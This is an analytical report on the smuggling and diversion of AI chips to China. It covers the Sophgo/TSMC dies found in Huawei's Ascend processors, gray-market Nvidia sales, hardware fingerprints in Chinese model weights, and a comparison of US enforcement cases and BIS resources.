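The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package. In an AI processor, logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data, as Epoch AI explains. Among Huawei's Ascend AI processors, the 910B has one large logic die, and the newer 910C has two of the same kind.

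Huawei's domestic option was SMIC, China's most advanced contract chip maker. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the capacity of SMIC's 7-nanometer line, the only one in China, at 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer, the disc on which a factory prints dies, has room for about 80 Ascend dies, but only about 16 on each SMIC wafer worked fully. At that rate, two million working dies would take 125,000 wafers, more than six months of the line's entire output. Huawei also needed the line for its phone processors.

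### From a dismantled card to Sophgo

The case came to light in October 2024 through TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, and ground down its processor to examine it. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the processor was a 910B with a die made by TSMC.

This was unexpected because earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer. An intermediary had to submit only the logic die to TSMC, and someone else could add the memory and other parts later. TSMC therefore need not have seen the whole processor, although Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* argued that Huawei could not have used an intermediary to get such a complex processor made without TSMC noticing.

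TSMC said it had contacted the US Commerce Department on its own initiative and knew of no investigation into itself, according to TechNode (2024). It also stopped shipping to Sophgo. Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B, as The Japan Times (2025) reported.

A TSMC die in a Huawei product could in principle have been left over from before the ban. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when the die matches a more recent order from another customer.

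BIS blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. The companies denied the alleged supply, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. A listing is an administrative decision that requires no trial, and it does not establish what TSMC's staff knew. TSMC may have been deceived, as Lenovo says it was in the Hao Global case, but Sophgo was openly Chinese, and the October 2023 rules already restricted powerful AI chips for any Chinese designer.

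### The possible penalty and the new foundry rules

Reuters' sources said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reports that the law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the unauthorized transactions, so a $1 billion maximum implies sales of about $500 million. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also puts the value of the wafers Huawei bought through Sophgo at about $500 million.

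Companies have settled similar cases for much less than the maximum penalty. Seagate paid a $300 million penalty for selling $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for $72 million of sales to Huawei, according to Morales's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (2026). The same ratios of penalty to sales would give TSMC a penalty of between $136 million and $250 million.

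Patel and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined", but Reuters had reported only that a fine was possible. BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty by early December 2026. In its annual report, quoted by Taipei Times (2025), TSMC gave "no assurance" that nobody would find compliance problems.

The case has had a clearer effect on the rules. In January 2025 BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires contract manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless they can show otherwise or BIS trusts the designer. CSIS expected the rule to end Huawei's access to TSMC, including access through shell companies.

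It then became unclear whether the foundry rule was still in force. Alper reported for Reuters that the Trump administration had said it would not enforce another chip regulation that the foundry rule refers to. A July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) warned that the resulting loophole was still open. In August, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked BIS whether it had found any chips diverted because manufacturers had ignored the rule.

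BIS tightened the rule in November 2026 by narrowing the ways a manufacturer can overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. A manufacturer can no longer rely on the customer's word for how powerful a design is. In response, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, including chips made with decade-old processes (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

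It is unclear whether Sophgo was the only front. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025) believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get TSMC to make server processors and network switches, but they gave little public evidence. Those parts are not AI processors, but making them in Taiwan would free capacity at SMIC for Ascend dies.

### How many dies TSMC made

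Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 2.9 million, and neither figure comes from a published invoice.

The reported $500 million is compatible with both counts, two million dies and 2.9 million. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, it would have bought 50,000 wafers, with room for four million dies. About half of those dies would have to work to give two million, and almost three-quarters to give 2.9 million. These fractions are sensitive to the wafer price, so the calculation can't settle which count is right.

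Huawei's shipments provide another rough check. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate them at 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These processors contain almost two million logic dies in total, and Huawei would have used about 2.5 million if we include those in processors that failed during assembly. SMIC made some of the dies, but SemiAnalysis said that the great majority came from TSMC and expected the stock to last into 2026. This favors an estimate of more than two million dies from TSMC, although the argument relies on the same firm's production estimates.

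### Converting dies into H100 equivalents

Each 910C processor contains two dies, and some packages fail when Huawei's suppliers join the dies to the memory. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of packages survived, while Epoch AI assumes 80%.

Patel, Nishball and Xie report that a Huawei system with 384 910Cs performs 300 petaflops (300 million billion operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 781 teraflops (trillion operations a second) per processor, compared with 989 for an H100, so each 910C counts as about 0.79 H100e. H100e is normally calculated using an 8-bit format, but the 910C lacks built-in support for it, so this comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic instead. Epoch AI makes the same substitution.

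Memory can also limit the total. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues. So the companies probably bought most of this memory lawfully, even though it went into processors with illegally obtained dies.

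Each 910C uses eight of these stacks, or four per die, so 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million. If Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, as Epoch AI assumes, it had 10.4 million stacks, enough for 2.6 million dies.

| Assumption | Dies used | Finished 910Cs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's minimum count, 75% survive packaging | 2.0 million | 750,000 | 590,000 |
| SemiAnalysis' count, limited by memory, 75% survive | 2.6 million | 975,000 | 770,000 |
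| SemiAnalysis' count, enough memory, 75% survive | 2.9 million | 1,090,000 | 860,000 |
| SemiAnalysis' count, enough memory, 80% survive | 2.9 million | 1,160,000 | 920,000 |

Huawei used many of the dies in 910Bs, which have one die each, but this has little effect on the totals if each die has about half the computing power of a 910C. The totals could be lower because dies made by SMIC needed memory from the same stockpile, or higher if Huawei also used smuggled or Chinese-made memory.

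The figures describe the chips' theoretical speed. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, and that the Ascend chips were unattractive for training new ones. If each 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, the lowest row falls to 450,000 H100e.

Even that exceeds the total for Epoch AI's list of alleged Nvidia diversions, roughly 282,000 H100e, so one front company may have supplied more compute than all those schemes together. The table's range is about four to six and a half times the estimate for the Supermicro case.

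Dollar values understate Sophgo's orders relative to the Supermicro case. The orders were worth $500 million, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment. But that price, about $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies, excludes the memory, the packaging, the rest of the server and Nvidia's profit margin.

### What a teardown can establish

TechInsights bought a product and looked inside, which required no informer and no permission to enter a building. In the Megaspeed case, by contrast, officials requested sales records from Nvidia and carried out an on-site check, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

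The evidence from a teardown is also hard to fake. Moving a serial-number sticker onto a fake server can make it look real, but a die's circuits are part of the silicon. To hide where a die came from, Huawei would have had to alter the die itself or keep outsiders from buying one.

One card shows only how one processor was made, but further samples have strengthened the case. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. TechInsights announced its own analysis of the 910C in August 2025. Strom reported in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C* that the analysis found parts from TSMC and the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

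If half of Huawei's dies had come from SMIC, five processors chosen at random would all contain TSMC dies only about 3% of the time. The real samples were probably not random, since buyers take whatever processors are available and processors from the same batch tend to share a supplier. The samples support the claim that TSMC made most of the early dies, but they can't be used to calculate its exact share.

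The method would be much less useful for the Nvidia cases. Nvidia's chips normally contain TSMC dies, so grinding down an H100 found in Shanghai would reveal nothing unusual.

A teardown also comes late. TechInsights could examine the 910B only after Huawei started selling it, and by then TSMC had already delivered a large stock of dies. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery, but the dies it had already delivered were not recovered. The teardown could not show how many there were. TSMC's invoices should show how many wafers Sophgo bought and when, but neither TSMC nor BIS appears to have published them.

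## Evidence from inside China on sellers and users

Reselling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China, so some vendors have shown reporters photographs, messages and contracts. Chinese companies also name the chips in planning and financing documents, and AI developers publish models that contain clues about the hardware they used. This evidence is more directly about the chips' users than the evidence in the American cases, but almost none of it has been tested in court.

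### Vendors in 2024

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were Nvidia products, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). According to Epoch AI, reporters contacted 25 of them, and many sellers handled dozens of chips a month. Buyers could usually get chips within weeks. In one small case, a Chinese student earned $600 as a courier, apparently for carrying six A100s.

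A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11 of them. In *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, Swanson and Fu describe a half-mile electronics market in Shenzhen where one vendor offered delivery in two weeks. Another said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A third businessman said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photos and a message to his supplier arranging an April delivery for $103 million.

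Counting sellers shows that a trade exists but gives a poor idea of its size. A vendor who needs two weeks to deliver probably doesn't hold the chips, and several vendors may be offering the same stock. The few large orders also affect the total far more than the number of sellers does. If 70 sellers each sold two dozen chips a month, their monthly total would be about 1,700, fewer than the single shipment from Hong Kong. Estimates based on seller counts therefore depend heavily on assumptions about the biggest sellers.

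The photos and the message make the $103 million order more credible than a vendor's claim alone would. But they came from a man who had a reason to look like a major supplier, and the message arranging a delivery doesn't prove that the delivery took place.

Epoch AI lists two more orders of this kind, one for 2,400 chips arranged by a broker known as William and one for 4,800 arranged by a broker known as Mike. William's order, for a Chinese electrical appliance company, was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled, and if it is right, Nvidia's inspection did not keep them out of China.

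### A billion dollars of chips in 2025

In mid-2025 the Financial Times reported a larger trade in newer chips. Several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May to suppliers of data centers that serve Chinese AI groups, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). The Financial Times estimated the sales at more than $1 billion in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). One distributor, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. The B200 was the most sought-after chip and was widely available.

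Contracts are better evidence than a vendor's account because two parties have agreed on goods and a price. They do not prove that the goods were delivered, and the $1 billion is the newspaper's estimate of their total value.

It is also a sum in gray-market dollars. Epoch AI converts it into about 24,000 chips, 55% of them B200s, or 44,000 H100e. At the manufacturer's prices behind its Supermicro estimate, that mix would cost about $32,000 per chip, so the conversion implies a markup of only about 30%. Epoch AI says elsewhere that resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The choice matters quite a lot:

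| Markup over the manufacturer's price | Chips for $1 billion | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,000 | 58,000 |
| About 30%, as Epoch AI's figures imply | 24,000 | 44,000 |
| 50% | 21,000 | 39,000 |
| 100% | 16,000 | 29,000 |

Some of these chips may already be included in the Supermicro case. The $510 million of servers in that indictment allegedly reached China just as the distributors were starting to sell B200s. Epoch AI notes that the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro as the assembler, particularly for Gate of the Era, though Dell and Asus servers were also on sale. Adding the $1 billion to the American cases could count the same servers twice.

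Nvidia replied that building data centers with smuggled products is inefficient. That may well be true, but a company that can't buy Blackwells legally has no efficient alternative.

A far larger claim had appeared by November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a report in The Information that Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies. These reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, about 50% more than the 157,000 in Epoch AI's whole list. The figure comes from two people who know her, and it is unclear how much of it overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. According to Moon (2026), in *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*, Bloomberg has also reported that Huang Le is at the center of a network of Chinese companies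 with smuggled chips, which supports the idea of a network but does not corroborate the count of 240,000.

### What resale prices can show

If smuggled chips were scarce, buyers would bid up the price. A gray-market price close to the official one therefore suggests plentiful supply.

The 2024 prices are inconsistent. The Journal's sellers asked around $300,000 for an eight-chip server. The Californian company EarthMade allegedly ordered restricted servers for $281,000 each in roughly the same period, so the markup in China would have been about 7%. But the $103 million order works out at about $50,000 per chip and Mike's at $48,000, roughly double the manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for an H100.

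The two comparisons may involve different goods. A server's price covers more than its chips, and a large order may also include networking equipment and delivery. The $300,000 server may have contained older chips. A useful price series would track the same model, sold in similar quantities, each month.

A low price shows only that supply is plentiful compared with demand. Demand for gray-market chips seemed to fall when the US lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a drop in prices that month would not have shown that smugglers were bringing in more chips.

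### The claims about DeepSeek

Vendors rarely tell reporters which AI companies buy from them. Most public debate about users has been about DeepSeek, and the claims involve different chips.

DeepSeek disclosed that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023. Critics suspected that DeepSeek also had H100s. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, said in congressional testimony that the H100 was never legally available in China, so if DeepSeek admitted using them, it would be confessing to activity illegal under US law. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence that it had no other chips. Silence about hardware is also common in the industry. According to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, DeepSeek's technical reports do not mention the Huawei chips it has reportedly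 used for training.

The best-documented claim concerns a lawful chip, the H800, and is not evidence of smuggling. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support, citing records that his committee on China had obtained from Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that the records describe an "optimized co-design" of algorithms and hardware for the H800. Moolenaar added that the Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models, according to Nellis's Reuters report, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026).

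The smuggling claims concern Nvidia's Blackwell chips and began with anonymous sources. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies had allegedly installed the chips in data centers in countries that allowed their sale, waited for server makers to inspect them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China.

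The Information had six sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, but published no documents. Nvidia called the account far-fetched. If the sources are right, the inspectors saw real, installed servers, unlike the replicas in the Supermicro indictment, and their finding was correct at the time. Opening the servers would not have revealed the later move. Only a second visit or some way to track the chips would have.

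Arab News reported that a senior Trump administration official repeated the claim in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a cluster at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* mentions that Washington was then deciding whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s, so the claim also bore on an ongoing policy dispute. The official may have had intelligence that reporters lacked, but outsiders could not check the claim.

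The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips, but DeepSeek does not seem to have removed all of them.

### Traces of Blackwells in published models

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, along with their weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. In November the nonprofit Unemployment Labs analyzed weights like these to work out which chips several Chinese companies had used (*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*).

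The method depends on how software sets a model's weights at the start of training. It fills them with numbers that look random but are fully determined by a starting value, the seed. A GPU divides this job among parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. The same seed therefore puts the same numbers in different positions in the weights on chips with different core counts. An H100, H200 or H800 has 132 cores, a B200 or B300 has 148, and a GB200 or GB300 has 152.

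Training then overwrites most of the pattern, but some weights hardly change, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in training. The researchers tried different seeds and thread counts until they found the combination that best reproduced the remaining pattern, then tested it on weights they had kept out of the search (Owen, 2026, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*).

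DeepSeek-V3 matches the older Hopper generation, V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. In a search through about 6 trillion combinations, the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each AI model matched to Blackwell chips ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

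An AMD chip in an unusual configuration can produce the same layout. The researchers ruled this out for V4-Flash by checking 377 values for which the two makers' chips give slightly different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's results in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The researchers could not rule out AMD for the other models but consider it very unlikely. US rules also restrict that AMD chip.

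So the anonymous sources were almost certainly right that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. They may also have been right about the number. Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000, if DeepSeek trained the model on the same hardware it started on.

The location of the Blackwells is still unproven. DeepSeek could have rented them in Malaysia, which is usually lawful, and the weights would look the same. The method also cannot settle the older suspicion about H100s, because the H100 and the H800 leave identical traces.

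Blackwell traces also turned up in models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. For five models from these three companies and DeepSeek, the estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwells, or roughly 17,000 to 23,000 H100e if each chip counts as much as a B200. That is less than a tenth of the total in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The estimates cover only the final training runs, and chips that companies use for experiments, or to run finished models for customers, leave no such trace. DeepSeek may also have used some of the same chips for both of its models, in which case the total counts them twice.

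The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others are still consistent with training on Nvidia's Hopper chips. This does not rule out the anonymous allegation that Alibaba received Supermicro servers, because the servers could have contained Hopper chips, or Alibaba could have used Blackwell chips for something other than training.

### Moonshot's rented servers

The evidence about Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, includes documents and an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director. In July 2026 he wrote that the company had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. The traces in Kimi K3 fit a GB300, but they don't show whether Moonshot bought the chips or rented them in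 Thailand.

In November Bloomberg reported on documents that place other Blackwell chips inside China. Grunewald identifies the documents as Chinese financing filings. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that they describe a deal in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with B300 chips, and that Moonshot disputes the documents. The servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

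These filings are the strongest evidence so far that a particular Chinese AI company used Blackwells in China. Financiers usually have reason to check that the equipment exists, although people can deceive them too. The quantity is small, since 32 servers with eight chips each hold 256 chips, or about 650 H100e.

The chips in the rented servers are probably not the ones used to produce Kimi K3, which matches the GB200 or GB300 and took an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 of them. A small part of an earlier model, Kimi K2.7-Code, matches the B200 or B300. The rented servers could have produced that part, but so could any other B200s or B300s.

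### Planned data centers in western China

Other Chinese documents cover far more chips. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reported plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in China's western deserts, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 of these projects in the last quarter of 2024. About 70% of the capacity, or 80,500 H100s and H200s, was meant for a single site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

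At one H100e per chip, the plans would come to about 115,000 H100e, slightly more than the gap at Megaspeed. But the documents contain no explanation of how the companies would get the chips, and the companies declined to give one when asked. Reporters saw construction under way in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, but found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so.

Some later coverage presented the plan as a purchase. The Asia Business Daily ran the headline *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, but the article describes chips that companies had scheduled for installation.

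A developer seeking approval has good reason to describe the data center it hopes to build, but it may later run short of money, fail to find a supplier or install Huawei processors instead. Even a funded order can fail, as in the Georgia case. If a project appears in both an approval and a tender, a careless count could also include its chips twice.

The filings show that many companies wanted restricted chips and felt safe naming them in official documents. The companies may have expected to find a supplier, since a data center is expensive to build and of little use without chips.

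American officials doubted that the Xinjiang projects would get their chips. People familiar with the US investigations told Bloomberg that there were banned chips in China, but in smaller numbers. They knew of no smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 and deliver them to one place, and none of them had previously heard of the projects.

The officials' doubts about the smugglers' capacity look weaker since the Supermicro indictment, which Epoch AI estimates involves about 80,000 chips. But those chips may have gone to many customers, so the officials could still be right that nobody had gathered 100,000 such chips at one site.

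### Procurement notices and repairs

Public universities and institutes in China publish notices of their purchases. For the Times' 2024 investigation, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the buyers were on the US Entity List for supporting China's military modernization.

A second search, covering July 2025 to January 2026, found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, according to C4ADS. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. The purchases were hard to spot because the chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials.

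Such notices help identify users but are a poor basis for counting chips. Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. Private companies such as DeepSeek don't have to publish their purchases. The average price of about $30,000 per chip would suggest a modest markup if the chips were H100s, but it is weak evidence about supply when the chip models are unknown.

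Repair shops could provide evidence of use, since a chip normally wears out only after someone has run it. Estimating the number of chips in use from repairs requires a failure rate. If shops repaired 100 H100s a month and owners sent in 5% of their chips each year, about 24,000 H100s would be in use, or 12,000 if they sent in 10%. Repairs of A100s are harder to interpret, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy that chip until October 2022, whereas they could never lawfully buy the H100.

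## How the cases were found and what they have in common

Chip smuggling comes to light in several ways. In the eleven cases or groups of cases compared below, the first known suspicion came from a seller's compliance staff in two, BIS in two, an anonymous tip in one, a teardown in one and reporters in one. For the other four, nobody has said publicly what started the investigation.

The delay in the table is the time from the first shipment to the first public charge. Where the date of the first shipment isn't public, the delay is counted from the alleged start of the scheme or, for Megaspeed, from the first imports. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) dates Janford's first deliveries to October 2024.

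| Case | Start | First known suspicion | Public charge | Delay in months | Size | Chips | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 2024 | By late 2024, company compliance staff | March 2026 | 21–27 | $2.5 billion of servers | H100, H200, B200 | None known |
| Megaspeed | 2023 | 2024, BIS | Dec 2026, against people allegedly acting for it | 35–47 | Gap of 50,000 chips | Mostly Blackwell | None known |
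| Operation Gatekeeper | Oct 2024 | By Feb 2025, BIS | Dec 2025 | 12 | 1,776 chips delivered by Hao Global | H100, H200 | Over $50 million of chips and cash |
| Janford Realtor | Sept 2023 | Not public | Nov 2025 | 13 | 400 chips delivered | A100, H100, H200 | 50 H200s and ten supercomputers stopped |
| ALX Solutions | Oct 2022 | Not public | Aug 2025 | 34 | About 1,600 chips | H100 | None known |
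| Georgia order | May 2023 | By April 2024, supplier's compliance staff | March 2026 | Nothing shipped | 600 controlled servers ordered | A100, H100, A800 | Nothing to recover |
| EarthMade | 2023 | Not public | Oct 2026 | 33–45 | Over $300 million of servers | Not public | None known |
| Aperia and Li (Singapore) | Nov 2023 | Anonymous tip, date not public | Feb 2025 | 15 | $390 million of servers | Not public | None known |
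| Keelung (Taiwan) | Not public | Not public | Aug 2026 | Unknown | 74 servers delivered | B300 | 56 servers stopped |
| Sophgo | Not public | Oct 2024, TechInsights | None; BIS blacklisting in Jan 2025 | No charge | 2 to 2.9 million dies | Huawei 910B dies | None known |
| Three brokers' orders in China | By 2024 | 2024, reporters | None | No charge | About 9,200 chips | H100, at least in part | None known |

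### About two years from shipment to charge

The table gives a delay for seven cases, and the median is Supermicro's, at roughly two years. The typical delay is probably longer, because a scheme that began in 2025 could appear in the table only if investigators caught it quickly, and the slower investigations are still secret.

Much of the delay came after someone was already suspicious. Supermicro's staff were auditing Company-1 more than 14 months before the indictment. BIS opened its Megaspeed inquiry at least 23 months before the first charges. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, BIS asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Huang Le.

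Prosecutors may have good reasons to wait, since they need messages, bank records and often evidence from abroad. They moved faster in Operation Gatekeeper, which was announced nine months after the shipment was detained in Atlanta. Many of the goods were still in American warehouses, and an undercover agent could deal with the smugglers directly.

The Megaspeed inquiry may also have lost time inside the government. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Commerce investigators' work "came to a sudden halt". A week later, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Justice had taken over the lead after the June 2025 visit. Both accounts may describe the same events, since the Commerce investigators could have seen a handover as a halt. But the departments did not address the claim that Nvidia had intervened.

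### What the schemes share

Most of the schemes used a middleman in a third country, usually Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and gave the seller false information about the end user. But Hao Global first told Lenovo that the user was American, some of the Keelung servers allegedly went straight to China, and Sophgo was openly a Chinese customer.

The goods also moved through ordinary commercial channels, with purchase orders, freight forwarders and bank transfers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists similar features in five American prosecutions: companies that looked legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia and relabeled goods. Many lawful sales also have the first two features, so they are poor warning signs on their own.

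Authorities rarely recovered chips. At Lenovo's prices, the $50 million from Operation Gatekeeper would equal at most 2,200 H100e. The stopped Janford shipments add about 130, the Keelung servers about 1,130, and Malaysia's two airport seizures up to 2,100. The total is at most about 5,600 H100e, or 2% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Officers stopped all of these chips on the way to China, and there is no public record of anyone recovering a chip after it arrived.

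### Where they differ

Prosecutors allege that insiders helped in the Supermicro and Keelung cases. Outsiders have to deceive the seller, and in Georgia they allegedly tried twice and failed. But a large scheme doesn't seem to require insiders. Lui allegedly moved more than $300 million of servers through EarthMade, and prosecutors have not charged anyone at his suppliers.

Buying patterns also varied. Company-1's orders were large enough to worry Supermicro's compliance staff, while ALX allegedly spread its exports over at least 21 shipments. Each shipment would have attracted less attention, but making so many created more chances for something to go wrong.

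The Sophgo case involved no Nvidia chips, so no one could have uncovered it by checking Nvidia's customer records or visiting a Malaysian data center.

### Which schemes are likely to be missing

The American cases came from places where American investigators could get evidence. They could obtain emails and invoices from US companies and payment records from US banks, and they could search a warehouse in New Jersey. The press cases depended on sellers in China who were willing to talk. A large Chinese organisation that bought chips for its own use through its own foreign subsidiary might leave much less of this evidence. It would not need to advertise, and its employees would have little reason to speak to reporters.

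Epoch AI recognises that such internal schemes are harder to see, but still assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through middlemen. One of its reasons is that every known diversion case involved them. This is a weak argument, because investigators and reporters are best placed to find cases with middlemen. Epoch AI also cites the open gray market in China, which is a better reason.

The Sophgo scheme, probably the largest in the table by computing power, suggests that the gap could be large. The dies were allegedly for Huawei's own processors, and the scheme was discovered only because Huawei sold some of those processors. If a company installs smuggled Nvidia chips in its own data center, outsiders can't buy them and take them apart, although any models the company publishes may contain traces of the hardware.

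Some purchases may also look domestic. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies in the United States that obtained Nvidia chips. Some of these companies later leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Many of these deals may be lawful, but the seller would record the chips as being in the United States, as with Hao Global's first order.

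On the other hand, one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. The charges against ALX's owners, for example, reach back almost three years. If each shipment had a 5% chance of starting an investigation, investigators would have about a two-in-three chance of catching a trader who made 21 shipments, and the trader's records could then reveal the other 20.

Messages are especially useful for this. Court records in the Georgia case include an exchange in which Zheng allegedly assured Kelly that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

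By the same arithmetic, a smuggler who made one very large shipment and then stopped would have a 95% chance of escaping notice, however many chips he moved. The public cases therefore probably cover persistent traders fairly well, and single large deals and internal purchases less well.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS received $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee. Its enforcement unit has $122 million of that and 299 positions, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026. Enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle", Kessler said in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). He asked for $301 million and 669 positions in fiscal 2027. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

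CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. That is more than BIS's yearly enforcement budget for all controlled exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, 2025) and 25 a year later, and it wants 65. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 of them all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week, and most of the goods would have had nothing to do with AI.

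More officers will help only if BIS sends them to the right places. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined checks on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked at transactions 12 months old, another went back as far as five years, and none made a risk assessment.

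Of the 676 checks in that audit, 544 had favorable results, 38 had unfavorable results, and officers could not complete the other 94. The auditors did not examine AI chips, but the weaknesses they found would matter for those chips too.

More funding alone may not fix this. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but the agency had no long-term plan for the staff it needed, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

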